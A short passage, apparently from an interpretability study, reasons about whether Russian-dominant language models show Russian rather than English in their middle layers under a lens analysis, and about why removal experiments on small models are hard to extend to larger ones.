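The Russian-dominant models should show the same pattern with Russian in place of English. If English words led in their middle layers too, the amount of English in training couldn't explain the pattern, and the experimenters would have to suspect the lens or the tokenizer.

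Models of this size can answer only fairly simple questions. The same removals would work on larger models with public weights, but those models have no Russian-dominant counterpart, so a drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret.
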